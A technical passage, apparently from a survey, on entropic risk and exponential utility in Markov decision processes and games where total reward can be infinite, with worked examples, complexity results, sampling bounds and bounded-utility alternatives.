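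Su and colleagues object that the risk factor is hard to interpret, but a chance of infinite reward gives it a concrete meaning. With b = 2, the bonus for a one-half chance is 1/γ, so 1/γ is the largest sure amount that the agent would give up for a coin toss that might bring an infinite total. In the four-state example, taking the chance means giving up 4 units (a total of 2 instead of 6 if the toss goes badly), so the agent should take it only if 1/γ is more than 4.

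Changing the base b has the same effect as rescaling γ, because b^(−γX) equals e^(−(γ ln b)X) and the score therefore depends only on the product γ ln b. For example, b = 2 with γ = 1 gives the same score as b = e with γ ≈ 0.69. Baier and colleagues keep the base adjustable because rational bases allow exact computation.

Raising γ never raises a strategy's score. If γ < γ′, then b^(−γX) equals b^(−γ′X) raised to the power γ/γ′. Since this exponent is below 1, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of b^(−γX) is at most the γ/γ′ power of the average of b^(−γ′X). Applying −(1/γ) log_b to both sides reverses the inequality, so the score at γ is at least the score at γ′. As γ rises from 0 to infinity, the score falls from the expectation to the worst case.

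#### When the risk factor is close to zero

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scales the utility function to (1 − e^(−γx))/γ, which ranks gambles in the same way as u with b = e. For a fixed finite x, this utility tends to x as γ falls to 0, so the agent becomes risk-neutral. An infinite total has utility 1/γ, which is finite for any positive γ but grows without bound as γ falls to 0.

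If q > 0, the score tends to ∞ as γ falls to 0, in agreement with the expectation. For every positive γ, "risk" with q = 0.9 scores 2 + 3.32/γ and the original scores 2 + 1/γ, so the first always scores higher, and the gap widens as γ shrinks. The two strategies tie only at γ = 0, where both scores are infinite.

If one strategy has a lower probability p of a finite total than another, it ranks higher once γ is small enough. As γ falls to 0, b^(−γX) tends to 1 on every run with a finite total and stays at 0 on every run with an infinite total, so the average E[b^(−γX)] tends to p. The strategy with the lower p therefore has the lower average for small enough γ, and a lower average means a higher rank. This holds even if the mean over runs with a finite total is infinite.

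If two strategies have the same p, their bonuses cancel, and their ranking depends on the entropic risks of their finite parts. When the finite parts have finite means, those risks tend to the means as γ tends to 0. So for small γ, the strategy with the larger chance of infinite reward ranks higher, and if the chances are equal, the one whose finite part has the larger mean ranks higher. This is the same two-part order, obtained here as a limit of ordinary expected-utility rankings.

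How small γ must be depends on the pair of strategies. For the pair whose finite parts are 6 or 3 and 0 or 10, entropic risk prefers the strategy with the higher mean only if γ is below about 0.064. The two-part order prefers a 0.500001 chance of an infinite total, with nothing otherwise, to a 0.5 chance with a million units otherwise, but entropic risk agrees only if γ is below about 3 × 10⁻¹². For any fixed γ, we can find a pair that entropic risk ranks differently from the two-part order by making the difference in q smaller or the finite sum larger. But a finite model has only finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, so a small enough γ ranks every pair of them as the two-part order does, except pairs with the same q and the same mean.

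Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the bare exponential, which is not mapped back into units of reward, does not become risk-neutral at γ = 0. In their setting all totals are finite, so the bare exponential becomes a constant and every strategy ties. When infinite totals are possible, the limit is p, which still separates strategies by their chance of infinite reward but ignores the size of the finite totals. Entropic risk recovers the means because its formula divides by γ.

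The St. Petersburg strategy has no finite mean, so its score keeps rising as γ falls toward 0, but very slowly. With b = 2, the score is about 10.6 at γ = 1/1,000 and about 20.6 at γ = 1/1,000,000, so even an almost risk-neutral agent would pay only a modest sum to play.

#### Mean and variance of the finite part

A series expansion shows what happens just above γ = 0. Let μ be the mean of the finite part and σ² its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For base e,

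ERisk(X | X < ∞) = μ − (γ/2) σ² + smaller terms.

For another base b, we replace γ with γ ln b. The expansion fails for the St. Petersburg strategy but holds for memoryless strategies in a finite model, because their long finite runs are rare enough to keep the variance finite.

Including the bonus, we get an approximation for the whole strategy:

ERisk(X) ≈ (1/γ) ln(1/p) + μ − (γ/2) σ².

The three terms are proportional to 1/γ, 1 and γ, so for small γ each one matters much more than the next. The agent first compares the chances of infinite reward, then the means, and if both are equal it prefers the smaller variance.

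For the totals 1, 2, 4 and 5, the mean is 3 and the variance is 2.5. At γ = 0.1 the approximation gives 2.875, and the exact value is 2.8754. At γ = 1 it gives 1.75 instead of 2.02, because the smaller terms it leaves out are no longer negligible. *RASR* (2022), a paper on cautious planning with uncertain models, lists the same expansion and notes that it is exact for a normal distribution.

The first two terms, μ − (γ/2) σ², are a poor criterion on their own because their value can fall when an outcome improves. Suppose the best of the four totals rises from 5 to 50. The mean rises to 14.25, but the variance rises to about 427, so at γ = 1 the two-term formula falls from 1.75 to about −199. Entropic risk rises slightly, because its remaining terms treat deviations above and below the mean differently. If the best total is infinite instead of 50, the variance of the whole strategy has no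 useful value, and variance can describe only the finite part.

#### When the risk factor is very large

As γ grows, the score tends to the worst total that the strategy might yield. Let m be this worst total, so that X is never below m except with probability 0. The score is then at least m. Next, choose any small ε > 0, and let δ be the probability that X is at most m + ε. This δ is positive, and the argument from the finiteness proof gives

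m ≤ ERisk(X) ≤ m + ε + (1/γ) log_b(1/δ).

The last term vanishes as γ grows, and ε was arbitrary, so the limit is m.

"Possible" here means having positive probability. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves this limit for games with several players and gives an example in which a payoff of 0 occurs only if one action repeats forever. That run has probability 0, so it does not affect the limit. For the same reason, the score of the St. Petersburg strategy tends to 2, not 0.

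In the four-state example, the scores tend to 2 for "risk" and 6 for "safe". If the unlucky branch is unchanged, the score for "risk" tends to 2 for every q < 1, whether q is 0.9 or one in a million. These versions of "risk" tie only in the limit, as at the other end of γ's range. For every finite γ, the version with the higher q scores higher because it yields the worst total less often.

Between the two extremes, the ranking of two strategies can change only finitely many times. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that the best strategy changes at only finitely many values of the risk factor γ when the process has a fixed number of steps. Each average is a finite sum of exponential functions of γ, and two such sums can be equal at only finitely many values unless they are identical. The same holds for two strategies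 with finitely many possible totals when one of those totals is ∞, because an infinite total adds 0 to the sum for every positive γ. A modeller who is unsure about γ can therefore look for the values at which the ranking changes.

### Why the units of reward matter

A risk factor makes sense only together with a unit of reward. Suppose we multiply every reward by a positive number c. From the definition,

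ERisk with factor γ, applied to cX = c · (ERisk with factor cγ, applied to X).

Multiplying the rewards by c thus makes the agent behave as if its risk factor had changed from γ to cγ, so the score does not simply grow by the factor c. To keep the same preferences, we have to divide γ by c.

Changing the units of reward without rescaling γ can reverse a ranking. If the rewards in the four-state example are in dollars, with b = 2 and γ = 1, "safe" beats "risk" by 6 to 3. In units of ten dollars, "safe" yields 0.6 and "risk" yields either 0.2 or ∞. If γ stays at 1, "risk" scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and beats "safe". If γ rises to 10, the bonus falls to 0.1 and "risk" scores 0.3, which is the old score of 3 in the new units.

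An agent that maximises expected reward doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every total by c multiplies every expectation by c. For entropic risk, Marthe and colleagues see a practical difficulty in finance, where amounts come in different currencies, and a milder one in decision processes, where modellers usually fix a standard scale for rewards. Baier and colleagues use the scaling rule to turn fractional rewards into whole numbers. They multiply the rewards by a common denominator D and divide γ by D, which leaves the negative exponential utility unchanged and multiplies the entropic risk by D.

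The same rule applies to the bonus, (1/γ) log_b(1/p). The bonus is an amount of reward and the probability p has no unit, so 1/γ must also be an amount of reward. The agent's risk factor, rather than any fact about the process itself, determines how many dollars a one-half chance of infinite reward is worth.

### Origins in operations research and finance

Howard and Matheson introduced exponential utility into Markov decision processes in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They wanted to maximise the certainty equivalent of the rewards for an agent with a constant attitude to risk. According to *Paper Note* (2024), an online summary of their article, the use of exponential utility rests on the delta property, the assumption that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too.

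Only linear and exponential utility functions have the delta property. Adding Δ to every total raises all certainty equivalents by Δ and so leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. Hence u(x + Δ), as a function of x, must rank gambles exactly as u(x) does. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so

u(x + Δ) = a(Δ) · u(x) + k(Δ),

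where a(Δ) and k(Δ) do not depend on x. If u is smooth, differentiating gives u′(x + Δ) = a(Δ) · u′(x). The slope of u changes by the same factor over every interval of length Δ, which means that it is either constant or exponential.

This result is a strong argument for entropic risk when totals may be infinite. A linear utility gives the expectation and has no upper bound. An exponential utility with a negative γ describes a risk-seeking agent and is also unbounded above. Only an exponential utility with a positive γ has the delta property and assigns a finite utility to an infinite total. An agent that doesn't require the delta property can use other bounded utilities.

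The delta property also means that earlier earnings do not affect how the agent ranks its remaining options, which simplifies the search for a best strategy. An agent that has already collected 1,000 units demands the same compensation for taking a given gamble as one that has collected nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that, apart from the risk-neutral case, only exponential utility has this property.

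For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson looked for the highest certainty equivalent per step in the long run instead of comparing total rewards. This criterion cannot distinguish "risk" from "safe" in the four-state example. Their certainty equivalents level off at 3 and 6, so both tend to 0 per step.

The finance literature arrived at the same formula by asking how much capital a risky investment needs. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, define the risk of an investment as the smallest sum that someone must add to make it acceptable. Let X be the net worth of the investment, and call it acceptable if the average of e^(−X) is at most 1. The required sum is then

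ln E[e^(−X)],

which is minus the entropic risk for b = e and γ = 1. The sign explains the confusing name. In finance a higher risk means that the investor needs more capital, which is bad. Authors who work with rewards usually reverse the sign. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, for example, define all their risk measures so that a higher value means less exposure to risk.

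An earlier theory of "coherent" risk measures required that doubling an investment exactly doubles its risk. But a very large holding may be hard to sell, so its risk can grow faster than its size. Föllmer and Schied therefore replaced this requirement, and a related one about sums of investments, with the weaker condition of convexity, under which spreading money over several investments does not increase risk. Entropic risk is convex, but it does not scale in proportion to the size of the investment.

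Their article also explains the word "entropic". Suppose that an imaginary opponent may replace the true probabilities P with other probabilities Q in order to make the average total low, but has to pay a penalty for departing from P. The penalty is the relative entropy H(Q|P), the average under Q of ln(Q/P), which is 0 if Q = P and positive otherwise. For b = e, the entropic risk is the lowest value that the opponent can achieve:

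ERisk(X) = minimum over Q of ( E_Q[X] + (1/γ) H(Q|P) ).

For the totals 1, 2, 4 and 5 with γ = 1, the opponent's best choice raises the probability of the lowest total from 0.25 to about 0.70. The average falls from 3 to 1.41, and the penalty is 0.61, so the sum is 2.02, as before. A larger γ reduces the penalty for any given change in the probabilities, so the opponent can lower the sum further.

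Föllmer and Schied consider only bounded amounts, but the formula extends to infinite totals and gives another interpretation of the bonus. If Q leaves any probability on an infinite total, the average under Q is infinite, so the opponent has to move all of the probability to runs with finite totals. The penalty for doing this is smallest when the opponent divides the probability of each of these runs by p. The ratio Q/P is then 1/p on each of them, and the penalty is (1/γ) ln(1/p). The bonus for a chance of infinite reward is therefore the smallest penalty the opponent can incur for ruling out an infinite total.

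## Computing the best strategy under entropic risk

Under entropic risk, the delta property makes the rewards an agent has already collected irrelevant to which action is best now. The agent therefore doesn't need to score every strategy that can use its whole history, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many.

### Why past rewards drop out

Suppose the agent has collected w so far and will collect a further Y. Its total is X = w + Y, and

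b^(−γX) = b^(−γw) · b^(−γY).

The agent can no longer change the factor b^(−γw), so it should minimise the average of b^(−γY), which does not depend on w.

Most utility functions do not split up like this. *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives an example in which a total cost of c has utility −√c. The agent must choose between paying 0.48 for certain and a gamble that costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal probability. If it has already paid 0.10, the gamble has an average utility of −0.748 and the certain payment has −0.762, so the agent gambles. If it has already paid 1.00, the gamble has −1.232 and the certain payment has −1.217, so it chooses the certain payment. A planner for this agent has to know what each path to a state has cost, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of states.

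Taking the logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum, but each logarithm is just a reward multiplied by a constant, so averaging the sum gives the expected total reward multiplied by that constant. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the average product and the average logarithm favor different actions. One action yields a product of 6 on average and the other always yields 4, but the second has the higher average logarithm (2 against 5/3, in base 2).

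Because past rewards drop out, we can also compute entropic risk in stages. If Z is something the agent learns partway through a run, then

ERisk(X) = ERisk( ERisk(X | Z) ).

This is called the tower property. For example, an agent will receive a total of 1, 2, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and first learns whether it will be one of the two low totals or one of the two high ones. With b = e and γ = 1, the low pair has an entropic risk of 1.38 and the high pair 4.38. A fair coin toss between 1.38 and 4.38 has an entropic risk of 2.02, the same as the original gamble.

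The expectation and the worst case, which are the two limits of entropic risk, also have the tower property. *RASR* cites a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that entropic risk and these two limits are the only convex risk measures with this property that depend only on the distribution of the total. The tower property implies that some best strategy remains best from every later point in the run, which Marthe and colleagues call the principle of optimality.

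When rewards are discounted, the best strategy may have to depend on the time, even over an endless run, as *RASR* shows. If the agent multiplies rewards t steps ahead by λᵗ, the scaling rule for entropic risk implies that it will treat gambles at that point as if its risk factor were γλᵗ, so it becomes less cautious as time passes. For example, let b = 2, γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, and suppose the agent must choose between 4 units for certain and a coin toss for 20 units or nothing. It takes the 4 units if the choice comes within the first 13 steps, and tosses the coin if it comes later.

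### The optimality equation

Let v(s) be the lowest negative exponential utility that the agent can achieve from state s. In s it collects r(s), which contributes the factor b^(−γr(s)), and then it should take the action with the lowest average value over the next states:

v(s) = b^(−γr(s)) · min over a of Σ Δ(s, a, s′) · v(s′),

where the sum is over all next states s′. Baier and colleagues prove that the best values always satisfy this equation. In a game, the minimum becomes a maximum in the states that Minimizer owns.

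For the four-state example with b = 2 and γ = 1, we get

- v(s1) = ¼ · min{ ½ v(s2) + ½ v(s3), v(s4) }
- v(s2) = ¼ · v(s2)
- v(s3) = v(s3)
- v(s4) = 1/16 · v(s3)

The second equation forces v(s2) = 0, but the third holds for any v(s3). If v(s3) = c, then v(s4) = c/16 and v(s1) = c/64, so there is a solution for every c. The problem is general because the equation only multiplies values and never adds a constant, so any multiple of a solution is also a solution.

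To fix the scale, Baier and colleagues set the value in two kinds of state:

- v(s) = 0 if the agent can ensure an infinite total from s with probability 1;
- v(s) = 1 if the agent cannot earn any reward from s.

Finding these states takes time at most quadratic in the number of states and transitions. It requires knowing which transitions are possible and which rewards are positive, but not the exact probabilities. In the example, s2 gets the value 0 and s3 gets 1. Then v(s4) = 1/16. At s1, the agent compares ½ for "risk" with 1/16 for "safe" and chooses "safe", the smaller. This gives v(s1) = 1/64, which corresponds to an entropic risk of 6.

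The equations can still have several solutions. Suppose we add a state w with no reward, in which the agent can wait or move to s4. Its equation is v(w) = min{ v(w), 1/16 }, which holds for every value from 0 to 1/16. The true value is 1/16, because the agent earns 4 if it moves and nothing if it waits forever. The correct solution is the largest one with no value above 1, and the linear program that Baier and colleagues use for a single reward-maximising agent finds it. However, they state that the smallest solution is correct, which is wrong here because the smallest solution is 0 and would mean an infinite score.

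The values alone also do not always determine a good strategy. In this state, waiting and moving both attain the minimum of 1/16, so an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily might wait forever. Among tied actions, it has to choose ones that eventually lead to a reward. Neither problem arises if, under every strategy and from every state, the run has a positive chance of reaching a positive reward or a state from which no reward is possible.

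### Counting only the first T steps

We can compute the correct solution by starting with the value 1 in every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the optimality equation. After T rounds, the values are the best possible when only the first T rewards count.

| Rounds | v(s1) | v(s2) | v(s3) | v(s4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
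| 3 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/16 |

From here on, only v(s2) changes, and it tends to 0. We did not have to set any values in advance.

The limit is correct in any decision process with non-negative rewards. We already know that, for each strategy, the average of b^(−γX) with X counting only the reward from the first T steps falls towards the average for the endless run as T grows. We can minimise over strategies and over T in either order and get the same result, so the best T-step values fall towards the best values for the endless run.

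The limit is also the largest solution with no value above 1. The starting values are at least as large as those of any such solution, and each round preserves this order.

Expected reward does not allow this kind of approximation when infinite totals are possible. The mean of "risk" after T steps is T + 1, which grows without limit, while its entropic risk settles at 3. The exact entropic risk after T steps is

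3 − log₂(1 + 4^(1−T)).

Each further step cuts the remaining error to about a quarter, and 12 steps bring it below one in a million.

The number of steps needed depends on the risk factor. At γ = 0.1, "risk" is better over an endless run, scoring 12 against 6 for "safe", but a planner that counts five steps or fewer still prefers "safe". At γ = 0.24, where the endless scores are 6.17 and 6, a planner must count at least 12 steps to prefer "risk". A cautious agent can ignore the distant future sooner, because a modest total reward already brings its utility close to the maximum.

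### Turning rewards into a chance of success

Since b^(−γr) lies between 0 and 1 for every non-negative reward r, we can treat it as a probability. Baier and colleagues use this to convert the problem into one of reaching a goal. They add a "success" state that the run never leaves. Each time the agent collects a reward r, the run jumps to "success" with probability 1 − b^(−γr), and otherwise it continues as before. The new transition probabilities are

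- from s to "success": 1 − b^(−γr(s))
- from s to s′ under action a: b^(−γr(s)) · Δ(s, a, s′)

(The published lemma has r(s′) instead of r(s) in the second formula. This must be a misprint, because the probabilities would not generally sum to 1.)

A run whose rewards sum to x avoids "success" with probability b^(−γx), the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. Averaged over all runs, the chance of never succeeding is E[b^(−γX)], the negative exponential utility. The agent should therefore maximise its chance of success.

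In the four-state example with b = 2 and γ = 1, the reward of 2 in s1 gives a ¾ chance of success. Under "risk", the remaining ¼ splits equally between s2 and s3. A run in s2 has a ¾ chance of success at every visit, so it eventually succeeds, while a run in s3 can no longer succeed. The chance of failure is therefore 1/8. Under "safe", the remaining ¼ goes to s4, where the reward of 4 leaves a 1/16 chance of continuing, so the chance of failure is 1/64. Taking −log₂ of 1/8 and 1/64 gives the same scores as before, 3 and 6.

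We can also picture the agent as trying to reach a hidden random target. The target exceeds x with probability b^(−γx), so with b = 2 and γ = 1 it has a 50% chance of being below 1 unit. Only an infinite total is certain to reach it. This exponential distribution is "memoryless", meaning that if the agent has collected w without reaching the target, the remaining distance has the same distribution as the original target. This also shows why past rewards don't matter.

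Baier and colleagues describe the agent's aim as minimising the chance of reaching a state with no further reward before the run succeeds. In the four-state example, this is equivalent to maximising the chance of success, because every run that never succeeds ends in s3. But an agent in the waiting state w can avoid s3 forever by doing nothing, which would meet the stated aim perfectly even though the run never succeeds. Maximising the chance of success gives the right answer in both cases.

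Koenig and Simmons had used such a conversion three decades earlier, for a risk-seeking agent that incurs costs on its way to a goal. In their version, the added state represents failure. If a total cost of c has utility 2^(−c), an action that costs 1 leads to failure with probability 0.5. For instance, a robot gripper takes one minute, counted as a cost of 1, to move a block. It puts the block in the right place with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops it on the table. The conversion changes the probabilities of these two outcomes to 0.05 and 0.45, and failure has the remaining 0.5. This lets a planner that can only maximise the probability of reaching a goal take costs into account.

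On a block-stacking problem with 162 states, the algorithm typically needed about five rounds of improving the plan. A risk-neutral agent should choose a plan that always takes six minutes, while a sufficiently risk-seeking one should choose a plan that takes 19.3 minutes on average but can finish in three.

For a risk-averse agent, the factors exceed 1 when rewards are negative and cannot be probabilities, so the conversion works only when every reward is zero or more.

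### Memoryless strategies and opponents

Earlier work had shown that memoryless deterministic strategies are enough to reach a goal with the highest possible probability. By the conversion, they are also enough for entropic risk, and in a game this holds for both players. Su and colleagues obtain a similar result for transient decision processes with both positive and negative rewards, and compute the best strategy with adapted versions of the standard algorithms.

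Maximizer can also guarantee the same entropic risk whether it commits to its strategy before or after seeing Minimizer's. Baier and colleagues derive this from a general theorem about games with bounded payoffs, which applies because b^(−γX) always lies between 0 and 1, even when the total reward X is infinite.

We can also convert any game about reaching a goal into one about entropic risk by giving a reward of 1 at every step once the run has reached the goal and 0 before then. The total reward is then infinite if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the negative exponential utility is the chance of missing the goal. An algorithm for entropic risk can therefore solve any game about reaching a goal, so computing entropic risk is at least as hard as solving these games.

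With more than two players, each with its own aims, a player may have no single best strategy. We can instead ask whether the game has an equilibrium, in which no player can raise its own score by changing only its own strategy. *Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) studies games in which each player has its own risk factor and receives a payoff when the run reaches a final state. In these games, an equilibrium always exists if no payoff is negative.

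When players use entropic risk, no algorithm can decide in general whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player's score lies within a given range. The same problem is undecidable for players who maximise expectation, so entropic risk is not the cause. The problem becomes decidable, though still hard (NP-complete), if each player considers only the best or only the worst payoff that has a positive probability. These games do not add up rewards along the way, so infinite totals do not occur.

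### How hard the exact computation is

The threshold problem asks whether the agent can ensure an entropic risk of at least t. For a decision process we can answer it with a linear program, which maximises the value of the starting state subject to

v(s) ≤ b^(−γr(s)) · Σ Δ(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

for every state s and action a, with the values 0 and 1 fixed as before. The agent can reach the threshold if the result is at most b^(−γt).

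Linear programs are usually easy to solve, but irrational numbers can make these ones difficult. Even when the total is 0 or 1 with equal probability, b = 2 and γ = 1 give an entropic risk of 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.415, which is irrational. With γ = ½, the negative exponential utility is irrational too, at about 0.854. A computer can calculate such numbers to any number of digits, but if the score exactly equals the threshold, more digits will never rule out that it falls short by a tiny amount. An exact algorithm therefore needs a known minimum size for any nonzero difference.

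How hard the problem is therefore depends mainly on the kind of numbers in the input:

| Input | Markov chains and decision processes | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with small whole-number rewards and simple fractions for γ and t | Polynomial time | NP ∩ coNP |
| Rational | Polynomial space | Polynomial space |
| Rational, except that b = e and γ is a fixed algebraic number | Exponential time | Exponential time |
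| Any numbers definable with exponentials | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |

Baier and colleagues proved the results in the first, second and fourth rows. "NP ∩ coNP" means that both answers have short proofs. To prove that Maximizer can reach the threshold, we give a memoryless strategy for Maximizer. Fixing that strategy leaves a decision process for Minimizer, which we can check in polynomial time. To prove that Maximizer cannot reach the threshold, we give a strategy for Minimizer.

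Schanuel's conjecture is an unproved statement about which algebraic equations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. Baier and colleagues needed it whenever b = e, the usual base in finance, even if all the other numbers were rational. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 conference paper, removes the need for the conjecture in this case.

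The threshold problem requires only powers of a fixed number, not the full exponential function. For many such numbers, including e, mathematicians know how close a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, evaluated at that number, can come to zero without being zero. This bound determines how many digits the algorithm needs before it can declare a tie. The result in the fourth row of the table, which allows more general inputs, still depends on the conjecture.

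Someone who only wants a good strategy usually doesn't need exact answers. For chains and decision processes, Baier and colleagues round the factors b^(−γr) and compute the best entropic risk to within any error ε. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, the number of digits of accuracy, log b, γ·r_max and 1/(γ·r_min), where r_max is the largest reward and r_min the smallest positive one. It therefore grows when some positive rewards are much smaller than 1/γ, as the number of steps does when we truncate. For games, their method needs polynomial space. They did not test the algorithms in practice, and they left open whether a faster exact method exists for chains with arbitrary rational inputs.

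### Planning and learning from samples

So far the agent has known every transition probability. If it doesn't know them, or if there are too many states to list, it has to learn from sampled runs. For a given strategy, it can simulate n runs, average b^(−γX) over them and convert the average into units of reward.

Estimating the average is easy because every value lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 runs bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true average with 95% confidence, whatever the model. Converting the average into a score is harder because the logarithm magnifies errors when the average is small. An error of 0.01 hardly matters if the true average is 0.5, but it can make the score meaningless if the true average is 0.001.

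The version of "risk" with a 0.999 chance of an infinite total has a score of 11.97 for b = 2 and γ = 1. If the agent estimates this score from 100 simulated runs, there is a 90% chance that all of them lead to s2 and the estimate is infinite.

Rare failures cause the same problem even when all totals are finite. Suppose that, with b = e and γ = 1, a strategy yields 20 units except in about two runs in a billion, when it yields nothing. Since e^(−20) is also about two in a billion, the failures contribute as much to the average as all the successful runs. They lower the score from 20 to 19.3, but the agent would see one only about once in half a billion runs on average.

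Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, turn this into a general limit. They consider tasks that last H steps and pay at most 1 unit per step. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and G the largest total that any run can achieve. For small ε, there are tasks on which every algorithm that reliably finds a strategy within ε of the best needs a number of runs proportional to at least

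S · A · H · e^(γG) / ε².

For a risk-averse agent, the hard tasks are ones in which failure has a probability of about e^(−γH), as in the example above.

They also give an algorithm that needs only this many runs, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee grew as e^(2γH), which is at least 22,000 times as large when γH = 10. The improvement comes partly from estimating the averages of exponentials directly and taking the logarithm only at the end. No algorithm can avoid the remaining exponential growth on every task.

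If infinite totals are possible, G is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. No method can fix this for the score itself. However many runs the agent has seen, it cannot tell a strategy whose total is certain to be infinite, which scores ∞, from one that fails so rarely that no failure has occurred yet.

Truncation gives a finite G, but the exponential factor can grow quickly with the number of steps. For "risk" with b = 2 and γ = 1, the largest total after T steps is 2T, so the factor is 4ᵀ. At T = 5, where the truncated score is already within 0.01 of its limit, the factor is about 1,000. At T = 12 it is about 17 million. A planner that knows the probabilities can add steps with little extra computation, but an agent that has to learn them may need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

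Discounting does not remove the exponential growth either. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* studies a discounted criterion that applies entropic risk at each step with the same risk factor, so a memoryless strategy is again enough. The number of samples still has to grow exponentially with 1/(1 − λ), which measures how far ahead the agent effectively looks. The paper gives a method that needs close to the minimum number of samples.

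Sampling can also help when the agent has a simulator but too many states to examine. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures from the current state and simulates promising actions most often. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the average cost at each decision with an estimate of entropic risk. They prove that the estimate at the root of the tree converges to the best achievable value, and test the method on problems including packing items into bins, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps.

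The guarantee assumes a fixed number of steps and bounded costs. For a single decision with costs between −R and R, the error bound after n simulations is proportional to e^(2γR)/√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many simulations. If γR rises by 1, keeping the same bound takes about 55 times as many.

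## Other measures that can stay finite

Entropic risk stays finite because a run with an infinite total adds nothing to the average of b^(−γX). A bounded utility function instead gives such a run a finite utility. Tail measures depend only on the worst runs, which may all have finite totals. Discounting changes the sum so that it is never infinite. The four-state example is a convenient test for all these measures because "risk" yields 2 or ∞ with equal probability and "safe" always yields 6.

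### Bounded utility functions

Let u be a continuous, strictly increasing utility function, and let u(∞) be the limit of u(x) as x grows. If this limit is infinite, every strategy with a positive chance of infinite reward has infinite average utility. If the limit is finite, the average utility is

E[u(X)] = p · E[u(X) | X < ∞] + q · u(∞).

This expected utility is below u(∞) whenever p > 0, because every finite total has a utility below u(∞). Some finite total then has this utility, so the certainty equivalent is finite. With any bounded utility function, as with entropic risk, a strategy has infinite value only if its total is certain to be infinite.

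Risk aversion alone does not guarantee a finite average utility. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, such as √x or log(1 + x), which both grow without limit. Under √x, "risk" has an average utility of ½ · √2 + ½ · ∞ = ∞, while "safe" has √6, or about 2.45. As we saw, an agent with this utility function turns down a lottery that would double its money on average, but it would give up any finite sum for a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite total.

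The certainty equivalent can be finite even if the agent isn't risk-averse at every level of reward. The utility function x²/(1 + x²) curves upwards until x is about 0.58, so an agent with very little reward seeks out risk. But the function approaches 1 as x grows, so the strategy "risk" has a finite certainty equivalent of 3.

A simpler example is u(x) = x/(1 + x), which also levels off at 1. A total of 2 has utility 2/3, and a total of 6 has utility 6/7. The average utility of "risk" is ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 1 = 5/6, which is the utility of 5 units, so "risk" is worth 5 and "safe" is worth 6.

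With this utility function, the chance of infinite reward multiplies the value of the finite part, whereas under entropic risk it adds a bonus. If the finite part has a certainty equivalent of c, the whole strategy has a certainty equivalent of

(1 + c)/p − 1.

A version of "risk" that leads to s2 with probability 0.9 is then worth 3/0.1 − 1 = 29 units, and one that leads there with probability 0.99 is worth 299. With b = 2 and γ = 1, the entropic risks of these two versions are only 5.32 and 8.64.

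### The price of leaving the exponential form

Suppose the agent has already earned w units when it reaches s1. "Risk" now yields w + 2 or ∞, and its certainty equivalent under u(x) = x/(1 + x) is 2(w + 3) − 1 = 2w + 5. "Safe" is worth w + 6. The agent therefore prefers "safe" if w is below 1 and "risk" if it is above 1. With entropic risk, the scores for "risk" and "safe" would be w + 3 and w + 6, so the agent would always prefer "safe".

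The flip occurs because the agent becomes more willing to take risks as its earnings grow. With w units in hand, it would give up w + 1 further units for a coin toss that might bring an infinite total. It also accepts smaller chances as w grows. If "risk" leads to s2 with probability q, the agent prefers it to "safe" once q exceeds 4/(w + 7). This threshold is 57% for an agent that starts with nothing and 0.1% for one that has 3,993 units.

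Many people would find this attitude reasonable, since a rich person can bear more risk than a poor one. But the best action in a state can then depend on earlier rewards. Suppose the agent earns 0 or 2 units with equal probability before it enters s1. Its best strategy is to choose "safe" after 0 and "risk" after 2, which is worth 7.24 units. Always choosing "safe" is worth 6.88 and always choosing "risk" is worth 6.5. Choosing at random in s1 gives a value between 6.5 and 6.88, so no memoryless strategy is best.

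*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with the same structure. An agent first gains or loses 1 unit at random, then chooses between a sure 1, a sure 0, and a coin toss for 0 or 3. Strategies that could use the first result did better than those that could not when the utility function was neither linear nor exponential, but had no advantage when it was exponential.

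*Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) reports Bäuerle and Rieder's proof that the agent needs to remember only the current state and the accumulated reward, plus the accumulated discount if there is one. A planner can therefore add the accumulated reward to the state and solve the larger model with standard methods. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends this method to agents that observe only part of the state. But the larger model needs a separate copy of each state for every total reward the agent might have reached, and over an endless run there may be infinitely many.

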